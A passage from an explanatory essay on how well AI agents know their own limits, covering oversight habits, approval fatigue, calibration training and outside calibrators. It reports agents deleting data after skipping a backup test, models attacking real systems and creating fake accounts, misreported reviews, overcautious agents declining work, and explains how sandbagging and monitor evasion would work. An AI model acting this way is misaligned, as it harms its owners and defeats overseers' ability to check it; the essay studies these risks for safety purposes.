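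Experts take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite the same interviews as evidence that developers treat an agent's plan as a good guide to what it will do. That assumption would have been harmful in the migration, where the plan looked sound and listed a backup as already in place.

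Mitchell and colleagues connect these habits to an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in.

People may approve dangerous actions when an agent asks for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for approval before running commands. When the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Testers might have been more careful with their own code, and Anthropic was using the results to justify asking for fewer approvals. But the testers knew that someone was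 evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

These results don't show that competence was the cause. People who see 50 prompts in a row may just get tired, and an incompetent agent that asked permission often enough would tire them too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this "approval fatigue" as a problem of its own.

Some of the decline in checking is also sensible. If a review takes an hour and an agent makes a serious mistake in one job out of five, its owner spends five hours reviewing, on average, for each mistake found. If the agent makes one in a hundred, that rises to a hundred hours. When a mistake takes 50 hours to repair, it makes sense to review every job by the first agent and none by the second. When it takes 1,000 hours, as in the migration, the owner should still review both.

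Experienced users give agents more freedom but still monitor them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. People seem to review plans more carefully than commands, even though strong planners usually get the plans right, so a single unsafe command can run without careful review.

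### Why an agent's limits are hard to guess

An owner with limited time wants to check only the parts of a job that the agent is likely to get wrong. This is fairly easy with a human colleague, because someone who can design a database can almost certainly count its tables. Language models' abilities are more uneven.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. The questions come in groups of four closely related variants. On single attempts, the five best models were right between 96% and 98% of the time. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related variants, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

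Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, answers four questions in a row correctly only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so the results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Still, an owner who sees a model answer one of these questions correctly can't safely assume it will answer the next variant correctly.

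The failures do have a pattern, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. An owner who knows this can check whatever depends on an image. But someone who has only watched an agent write excellent code would have no reason to doubt its reading of a chart. The test covers single questions, and the researchers didn't ask the models to predict their own mistakes. An agent that could predict them would make this unevenness much less dangerous, because it could tell the owner what to check.

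### Fewer failures and higher stakes

The most obvious objection to this argument is that capable agents fail less often and may also behave more carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and was much less likely to leave flawed code unreported. If an owner replaces a weak agent with a strong one and changes nothing else, the expected loss should fall.

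But owners do change other things. The expected loss per job is

failure rate × share of failures that nobody catches in time × loss from an uncaught failure.

The figures below are invented to show how the three factors interact. The last two rows assume that an agent with better self-knowledge would hand back four out of five jobs it would otherwise fail, and that handing them back causes no losses.

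| | Weak planner, small jobs | Strong planner, same jobs and checks | Strong planner, large jobs and fewer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Failures nobody catches in time | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Loss from an uncaught failure | 100 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Expected loss per job | 2 hours | 0.5 hours | 25 hours |
| Expected loss with better self-knowledge | 0.4 hours | 0.1 hours | 5 hours |
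| Cost of poor self-knowledge | 1.6 hours | 0.4 hours | 20 hours |

The strong planner fails a quarter as often, so the expected loss rises only if the product of the other two factors grows more than fourfold. In the last column it grows fiftyfold. Even with the small jobs, a rise in the share of failures that go uncaught from 10% to 50% would raise the expected loss from 2 hours to 2.5.

The argument rests on the comparison between the second and third columns. Strong planning by itself reduces the harm from poor self-knowledge, because there are fewer failures to foresee. It increases that harm when owners respond by giving the agent bigger jobs and less supervision. They may be right to do so, since a large job is also worth more when it succeeds, and the strong planner could easily be the better choice despite its higher expected loss.

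Anthropic has made a similar argument about its own models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described the model as the company's best-aligned so far but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's explanation that a careful, experienced mountain guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients follow the experienced guide on harder climbs.

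Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) notes that people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model, and rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". After its models attacked real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from very low to low. Both assessments concern misaligned behaviour, and the *Alignment Risk Update* explicitly excludes honest mistakes. They show that one developer expects wider use to increase the risk from misalignment more than better behaviour reduces it, but they don't measure the effect for overconfidence.

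### Planning to test oneself

A strong planner can also make up for poor self-knowledge by putting tests into its plan. The migration agent skipped the trial restore because it put the chance of a failed restore at 2%. With a 5% chance of needing the backup, a loss of 1,000 hours and a trial that takes two, the trial is worth running when

0.05 × q × 1,000 > 2,

where q is the agent's estimate of the chance that a restore would fail. This holds for any q above 4%. The agent didn't need to know about the encryption key, or to have an accurate forecast. It only had to be slightly more than twice as doubtful as it was. A fixed rule to test every backup before deleting anything would have worked even without that doubt.

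This reply is strong when a job has a few obviously dangerous steps, but weaker when the danger could be almost anywhere. If a plan depends on a hundred assumptions that each take two hours to test, testing them all would take 200 hours, so the agent has to choose which to test. It will tend to test the assumptions it already doubts and skip those it is wrongly sure of. An agent that compares many plans may also favour those with fewer tests, because they look faster and its confidence makes the tests seem unnecessary.

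Tests help most when their results leave little room for interpretation. For example, a restored database either contains the customer records or doesn't. Anthropic's internal research model ran experiments to check whether the internet it could reach was real, and still concluded that it was inside a replica.

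## Underestimated abilities, and the risks of accurate self-knowledge

Testing its own abilities should help an agent that underestimates them as well as one that overestimates them, but recent models seem to learn little from such tests. When Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, gave models web access and let them run code to measure their own abilities, the models' estimates barely changed.

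### Models that don't know which model they are

Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally tell a chatbot its name. The models could make several guesses and give each a probability. They correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version (Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, for example) or even their tier, such as the small Haiku or the larger Opus.

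Recent models also rated their abilities too low. Variengien had them estimate their score on an index that Epoch AI uses to compare models' general capability. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. Variengien calls these "quick experimental results". A model may not understand the index's scale, but that wouldn't explain why two such different models rated themselves about the same.

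When the models did raise their estimates, they mostly did so because they had worked out when their knowledge ended and concluded that they must be newer than that date. Variengien suspects that models base their picture of themselves on what their training text says about older models, and hardly at all on the millions of hard tasks they solved in training. This is plausible because such training rewards a model for solving a task but doesn't require it to remember how often it succeeded.

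Models' time estimates fit the same explanation. The blog post *coding agents sense of time* describes a study in which models predicted "human-scale minutes" for tasks that took them seconds. In *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a post about the AgentTime experiments, Claude Fable 5 overestimated its running time threefold and GPT-5.6 Sol sevenfold. Training text contains much more about how long people take to write software than about how long a particular new model takes.

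Models also have trouble recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models could tell their own text from other models' text, and described the result as an "incapability".

### Right answers that GPT-5 said it didn't know

A model can also underestimate what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts include monthly inflation figures, share prices and Federal Reserve interest rate decisions.

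For each fact, a model first had to choose the correct value from four options, or three for the interest rate decisions. In a separate session it saw every value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with an admission that it was guessing. To measure knowledge, Qian and colleagues left out the numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. On the remaining 1,340 facts, guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

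| Model | Right answers | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The first two columns cover different sets of facts, because the researchers counted claims over all 2,226. On the 1,340 facts alone, the published breakdown implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%, which is still far below 76%.

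GPT-5 was right much more often when it said it knew, so its claims were informative. Part of that difference arose because it denied knowing anything from after its training data ended. Within the same period, the accuracy gap averaged 18 percentage points.

The gap between what GPT-5 knew and what it claimed to know was largest for share prices, where it chose the right value 59% of the time but claimed to know it 5% of the time. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" $55.51, which was correct.

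A denial of this kind can be true. Saying "I know this value" is a stronger claim than picking the most likely of four options, and a model that is 75% sure might reasonably not claim that much. The denial misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the model has no useful information.

The two small Qwen models made the opposite error, claiming to know roughly 70% of the facts when their accuracy was not far above chance. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures show that both errors occur but not how common either is today.

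### Low self-ratings and overconfident forecasts

Models that underrate their general ability can still be overconfident about a particular task, because they may base the two judgements on different evidence. A model may judge its general ability from what people wrote about its predecessors. But to predict whether it can migrate a particular database, it may sketch a solution, see nothing wrong with it and forecast success. It could therefore estimate that it completes about half of such jobs, yet give each one an 80% chance of success.

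Forecasts that respond too weakly to difficulty produce the same combination. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that Claude Opus 5 underrated its work by 11 to 15 points after rebuilding programs from their compiled versions. It gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. On the failed PHP rebuild, its actual score was more than 80 points lower than on those runs, but its self-rating was only about 16 points lower.

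After Opus 5 finished, the researchers asked it in a separate message how well it had done, which may have lowered some of these ratings by suggesting that something was wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol received the same question and overrated itself by 7 points.

An owner therefore can't assume that an agent that underestimates itself on routine work will be cautious on difficult work. If the agent keeps doing better than it predicted and the owner responds by assigning harder jobs, forecasts in the same narrow range may be too high.

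### What underestimation costs

An agent that underrates itself declines work it could have done. Suppose each completed job saves its owner 10 hours and each failed one wastes 90. The agent should then attempt a job only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it succeeds 97% of the time, attempting a job saves 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 90, or 7 hours on average. But if it estimates its chance at 86% every time and follows the rule, it declines every job and saves its owner no time.

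Unnecessary questions also make the necessary ones less effective. In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers refused dangerous commands less often after seeing many prompts. If the agent first asks for approval of 50 harmless steps, its owner may approve the deletion of the old tables without much thought.

Underconfidence can waste effort even when the agent doesn't hand the job back. Liu and colleagues note that underconfident students may allocate their effort inefficiently. An agent could likewise spend an hour looking up things it already knows, leaving less of its budget for testing a backup it has never tried.

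Evaluators can also be misled if they rely on what a model says about itself. Qian and colleagues show this with backtests, which check a forecasting method on past events. A backtest is only fair if the model doesn't already know what happened, so an analyst might keep just the facts that the model says it doesn't know. Within the period that GPT-5's knowledge covered, this filter kept 46% of the facts, and GPT-5 was right on 75% of those. On facts from after that period, it was right on 33%. The analyst would have mistaken what was mostly memory for forecasting skill.

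Telling GPT-5 to answer as if it were a date in the past reduced its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The instruction changed how GPT-5 described its answers but didn't remove what it knew.

The knowledge cutoff dates companies publish for their models aren't a perfect substitute. *FinCutBench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of financial facts ran two months past its official cutoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol's ran four months past. For the Claude and Gemini models, the measured and published dates agreed closely.

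The same problem could affect tests for dangerous abilities. A model that mistakes itself for one of its predecessors might sincerely say that it can't do something it can do. Its developer would then underestimate the danger. Evaluators can avoid this by having the model attempt the task under controlled conditions.

### When a weaker agent is the safer choice

Whether an owner should prefer a weak planner that knows its limits depends mainly on how much damage a ruined job does. Suppose a strong planner with poor self-knowledge completes 475 of 500 jobs and ruins 25, while the weak planner completes 200, hands back 299 and ruins one. Each completed job saves 10 hours, and each returned job takes an hour of the owner's time.

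| Loss from a ruined job | Net hours saved by the strong planner | Net hours saved by the weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 4,500 | 1,691 |
| 100 hours | 2,250 | 1,601 |
| 1,000 hours | −20,250 | 701 |

With these invented figures, the weaker agent becomes the better choice once a ruined job loses more than about 127 hours. It is therefore the better choice for a database migration that could lose 1,000 hours of work, but not for a bug fix that the owner can undo in a minute.

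The comparison assumes that somebody can do the 299 jobs the agent hands back, and that waiting does no harm. If the job is to close a security hole before attackers find it, the hole stays open when the agent gives up, even if its note accurately explains why.

It also assumes that such an agent exists, and small models often don't fit the description. The Qwen models in FinDendro claimed the most knowledge but had the least, and the small models in *Blind Spots* were more overconfident than the large one. An owner who picks a small model for safety may get both weak planning and poor self-knowledge. It may be easier to keep the strong planner and have the harness require a trial restore before any deletion.

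### How self-knowledge could help an agent do harm

Barkan and colleagues point out that better self-knowledge could also help an agent with harmful aims, or a person who misuses an agent. In a cyberattack, for example, a failed action can lead to detection. An agent that can predict its failures can avoid them, so it has more potential for misuse than an equally skilled agent that can't.

Suppose an agent with harmful aims has ten opportunities to act, of which two would succeed and eight would fail and expose it. An overconfident agent that can't tell them apart picks one at random and has an 80% chance of being exposed. An agent that can always tell them apart picks one of the two that would succeed. Both agents need the same skills to carry out the act.

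An agent with calibration but no discrimination may know that its overall chance of success is 20%, but not which attempts would succeed. It will hold back if being caught would be as bad for it as success would be good. It then makes fewer harmful attempts, but its overseers also have fewer chances to discover what it is trying to do. Correcting an agent's average overconfidence is therefore less worrying than teaching it to recognise which attempts would succeed.

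Barkan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. To hit a chosen score, the model has to predict accurately which questions it can answer. A model might predict that it can answer 90 of 100 questions when it can really answer only 60 of those 90. To score 50, it would try 50 of the 90, chosen at random, and deliberately get the other 50 questions on the test wrong. It would end up with about 33. Barkan and colleagues expect that the models they tested would undershoot by a large and probably detectable amount.

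They conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits several risks from misaligned models, including attempts to gain resources or escape oversight, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only in tests, which is one reason to doubt the low rates of harmful action among newer Claude models. Accurate knowledge of its past actions seems less dangerous, because the model would mainly use it to report its work correctly. An agent could also use that knowledge to hide something, but a false account would still conflict with the harness's log.

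### Why overconfidence is a weak safeguard

The case for leaving agents overconfident depends on failed attempts being harmless, or at least less harmful than successful ones. But a failed attack can still do a good deal of damage, for example by destroying or exposing data. The fake accounts that Claude Mythos 5 created during the AISI incident would have been harmful whether or not the project's maintainer accepted the malicious code.

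Failure also protects people only if someone notices it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged almost none of what Mythos 5 did in its hacking exercise. When failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed, a person misusing an agent can try again, so accurate forecasts of the agent's success help them little. The forecasts matter most when a single failure would end the attempt.

Any protection that overconfidence gives is also likely to shrink, even if no one intends it. Rising success rates reduce overconfidence even if forecasts stay the same, and some models in the contract experiment became more selective after seeing their own failures. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to improve forecasts, because customers want agents that don't damage their databases. A safety plan that relied on poor forecasts could fail with the next model release.

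Meanwhile, the same forecasts would help honest agents to stop before doing damage, and this benefit arises far more often. Let h be the share of jobs with a harmful aim, b the damage that better self-knowledge prevents in an average honest job, and c the extra damage that it makes possible in an average harmful one. Better self-knowledge reduces total damage when

(1 − h) × b > h × c.

If one job in 10,000 has a harmful aim and b is 20 hours of work, the harm outweighs the benefit only if c exceeds about 200,000 hours, or roughly a hundred working years. Most misuse of agents probably does less extra damage than that, but a catastrophe could do far more. The calculation supports better self-knowledge for ordinary agents, but it is of little use for a model that might be capable of causing a catastrophe. Whether such a model should know its limits better depends on how likely it is to have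 harmful aims and on whether other safeguards would stop it, and nobody has measured either well.

### Forecasts that only the overseer sees

A separate system could make the forecasts and show them only to the overseer, which would keep much of the benefit. This system would read each task and the record so far, and the harness would pause the job when the forecast fell too low. The agent wouldn't need to see the forecasts or know why the job had stopped.

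This seems feasible, because Xiao and colleagues found that one model can learn to predict another's mistakes as well as that model can predict its own. External calibrators, which correct or replace an agent's forecasts, can use the same kind of record. They are much less useful during a run, where the early-warning methods that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested barely beat guessing.

Keeping the forecasts secret has limits. An agent that sees which of its jobs the overseer stops can learn something about its weaknesses, and an agent that keeps notes between jobs can learn more. Secrecy also works only if the overseer controls the system, since anyone can download an open model, record its results and train a predictor on them. A separate forecaster also doesn't stop an agent from gaining accurate self-knowledge in its ordinary training.

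Overseers also can't learn much about an agent's hidden attempts from its forecasts for assigned jobs. An overseer may know that the agent has a 95% chance of completing a migration without knowing whether it could evade a monitor while doing so. Barkan and colleagues propose measuring this directly in control evaluations, where researchers have a model try to get past its monitors under controlled conditions. By asking the model for forecasts in advance, researchers could learn how reliably it recognises an opportunity that would work, and use the result to estimate the risk of losing control of it.

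## Training models to know their limits

Developers can also try to train an agent to predict its own success more accurately. To do that, they need to know why ordinary training leaves models overconfident.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know".

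Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the rest. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets about 64 right and 36 wrong overall. The other answers "I don't know" to those 40 and gets none wrong, but it ranks lower because it scores only 60. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench. On that test, an agent that hands back a software issue with an accurate note scores the same as one that submits a broken patch.

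They propose subtracting k points for each wrong answer. By the earlier rule for deciding whether to attempt a task, with a gain of 1 and a loss of k, answering is then worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). To put that threshold at a confidence of t, the test should set

k = t/(1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. With the threshold at 0.75, the guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6 points, on average. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to state the threshold in their instructions. Adding a few separate tests for hallucination would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

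This argument explains why models guess, but not why they overstate their confidence. A model could guess an answer that has a 10% chance of being right and accurately report that chance. Grading by correctness alone neither rewards nor penalises false statements of confidence.

Preference optimisation, in which developers train a model on pairs of better and worse replies, also seems to raise confidence directly. Moon compared four families of open models before and after this training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by about 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the increase, and AUROC stayed about the same, so the training had made the models' probabilities more extreme without changing how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

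### Whether better incentives are enough

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that incentives can't produce reliable abstention, because language models have no mechanism for detecting that information is missing. In its experiments, an external filter stopped every false answer. But a filter that blocks whatever it can't confirm would do that with any model, so the result doesn't show that models know nothing about the limits of their knowledge. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a financial fact, which suggests it knows something about those limits.

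A reward for abstaining helps only if the model can tell which answers to withhold. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and bad incentives, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they don't separate the two experimentally.

The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested four leading models with stated thresholds. According to Moon, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

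Developers could instead train a model to follow the threshold. An early effort put random thresholds in the prompts and applied the matching penalties, but the model ignored the thresholds. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this to the training method, which compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in their scores by the spread of scores within the group. Suppose that six of eight attempts abstain and two are wrong. The size of the penalty then cancels out, so each abstention counts as +0.58 and each wrong answer as −1.73, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9.

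He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties, which would otherwise have dominated the training. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, a model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on 19% of questions to abstaining on 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, averaged over eight tests. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy fell well short of the 90% target.

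Such training can also be fragile. Moon used examples to train a model to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 90%. After training on four thresholds instead of two, the model correctly answered more questions at lower thresholds than at higher ones, but the extra line still made it answer almost everything.

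### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q, and used the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

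p² − (q − p)².

The model earns the highest average reward, p², when its stated confidence q equals p, its true chance of being right. Since p² grows with p, the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, and 0.27 if it states 90%.

Some proper scoring rules don't work here because a model can score higher by giving an answer it knows is false. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence for a given answer, but an answer with an honest 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. With the Brier score, the wrong answer also scores 0, but the honest 50% answer averages 0.25.

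Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six unfamiliar sets of questions.

| | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Correctness and Brier score |
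|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, unfamiliar questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar questions | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Training for correctness alone made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions. The combined reward halved the calibration error on these questions, but the error was still seven times as large as on HotpotQA. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Its AUROC, however, was nearly as good on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones.

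Changing the reward improved calibration more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for correctness to analyse its doubts, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without this prompt.

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy in this experiment, but it roughly halved the accuracy of Xuan and colleagues' small search agent on one set of questions.

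### Choosing to solve or delegate

An agent's owner may only need it to decide who should do a task. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or delegate it to a stronger system.

Untrained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B models chose to attempt all 722 programming problems they were given, although single attempts succeeded only 56% and 68% of the time, respectively.

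To create the training data, Yang and colleagues had each model try every problem five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three attempts were. The maths rule is generous, because a problem that the model solves 20% of the time counts as solvable about two times in three. An owner whose agent gets only one attempt would need a stricter rule.

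Training on the correct choices as examples often made the models worse at solving problems. On average they kept only 34% of their earlier performance in maths and 20% in science. The labels in the training data also became outdated, because they described what a model could do before it got worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for choosing correctly, left its problem-solving intact on average.

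The choices also improved. Yang and colleagues measured this with macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable problems and equals 1 when every choice is right. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.51 to 0.80 in maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science.

A model can delegate about the right number of problems but pick the wrong ones. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on examples with explanations by a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of maths problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices to solve or delegate were right, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem. The version trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

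Some of this skill carried over to programming. After training on maths alone, Qwen3-1.7B attempted 83% of the programming problems instead of all of them, and macro F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64. But it still solved only 58% in a single attempt.

The models seem to have learned something about themselves as well as about which problems are hard. Yang and colleagues compared the models' choices with the results of another model, OLMoE, on the same programming problems. When they held OLMoE's success rate constant, each model's choices still correlated with its own success rate, at between 0.22 and 0.32. The correlation with OLMoE's success rate was below 0.1 when they held the model's own rate constant. The effect is modest, but Xiao and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Llama to predict its own answers to exam questions.

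### When confidence follows consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns when researchers train it to predict its own accuracy. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model had to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the correct option. Training raised the average correlation between prediction and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics that the researchers had kept out of the training data. (The untrained models stated a number in words, while the researchers read the trained models' predictions from their internal activity, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.)

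The predictions followed accuracy closely only on questions similar to the training data. Elsewhere they followed what Yax and colleagues call output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option over the others, whether or not that option is right. For a question with M options, it is

1 − H/log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Equal probabilities give 0, and complete certainty gives 1.

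Suppose a model faces two questions with four options each. On both, it gives one option a 97% probability and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 both times. If the 97% option is right on the first question and wrong on the second, the model's accuracy is 0.97 on the first and 0.01 on the second. A forecast that follows consistency will be high for both questions and miss the error. Asking the model again won't help, because it will almost always give the same wrong answer.

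This happened in the medical tests, where Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some specialities and tested on others. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and they were far too high on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. In arithmetic, where the new problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medical questions, their predictions followed consistency again.

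Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its track record on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could. On other topics it can rely only on its own beliefs, and it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Consistency is still useful, because a competent model is usually consistent when it is right.

The models were small and answered without reasoning first. Larger models that can check their work may catch some of these errors, though the study gives no evidence either way.

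### An outside calibrator that reads the whole run

A separate calibrator leaves the agent unchanged, so it can't damage the agent's abilities. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built one called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. Its input is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote during the run. From these the calibrator computes 48 features, which describe:

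- how certainty changes from step to step
- how much it varies within a step
- how certain the model was in the first and last steps
- how many steps the run had and how long they were

It then combines the features into a forecast,

σ(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b),

where each x is a feature, each w its weight, and σ the function that Platt scaling uses to turn any number into a probability. The weights come from past runs with known results. A simple formula suits this problem because labelled runs are expensive. With 100 to 400 of them, it had lower and steadier errors than neural networks did. One version also sets the weights of less useful features to zero.

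The table compares that version with the agents' stated confidence on three sets of questions.

| | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, calibrator | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

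On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error almost disappeared, but AUROC barely rose. Agents fail most of these questions, so lowering every forecast would account for most of the improvement in calibration. Zhang and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which left an error of about 0.43, presumably because it can't move a forecast from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling can, so it would have been a fairer comparison.

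The results also depended on the calibrator's training data. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself, but on GPQA its calibration error was 0.30, three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA. Another calibrator, trained on a broad set of multiple-choice questions, had a calibration error of 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.03 for one trained on that exam. Both had an AUROC of about 0.64, so they ranked the runs about equally well, but the broadly trained one was much less accurate at estimating how often runs succeeded.

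The hardest test was GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require planning and tools. A calibrator trained on seven other sets of questions had a calibration error of 0.12 on GAIA, slightly better than the 0.14 of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself. It was worse at telling successful runs from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.65 compared with 0.69. An owner could use it to estimate how many runs had failed, but it would often be wrong about which ones.

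The calibrator uses only token probabilities, so it depends on signs of hesitation in the text. An agent that is confident but wrong about its backup may show no hesitation in any command it writes.

### What remains untested on long tasks

Most of these experiments used questions with short answers. Hathidara and Xuan's team did train agents, but only small ones. None of the studies trained an agent on jobs that would take a person hours.

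The evidence from larger agents is less direct. Rewarding a version of Mythos 5 for accepting that a task is impossible reduced its biased reasoning. OpenAI used similar training, but its later GPT-5.6 models still misreported most of their incomplete reviews. So rewards can influence whether an agent admits that it is stuck, but they may not improve every kind of report.

Long jobs also make training harder. Attempting 1,000 short questions five times each takes little computing, but attempting 1,000 weekend-long migrations five times each would take 5,000 weekends of computing, even if many ran at once. Each run also yields only one final result, which doesn't show which of 40 steps deserved less confidence. Where software can check the outcome, developers could instead score forecasts about individual steps, such as whether a restore will work.

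The job an owner gives an agent may be unlike anything in the training data, and the agent can't learn from training which permissions it will have. It could still learn that encrypted backups often fail to restore, which would make it more likely to test one.

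## Making autonomy depend on tests of self-knowledge

An owner who can't train an agent to know its limits can still restrict what it does alone. The owner can test the agent before deployment and use the results to decide how much autonomy to give it. For example, the owner might let it migrate databases unsupervised only if it noticed nearly all the unusable backups in a trial. The owner can also add an action gate, which checks each action as the agent proposes it and sends doubtful ones to a person. A gate could have stopped the migration agent just before it deleted the old tables.

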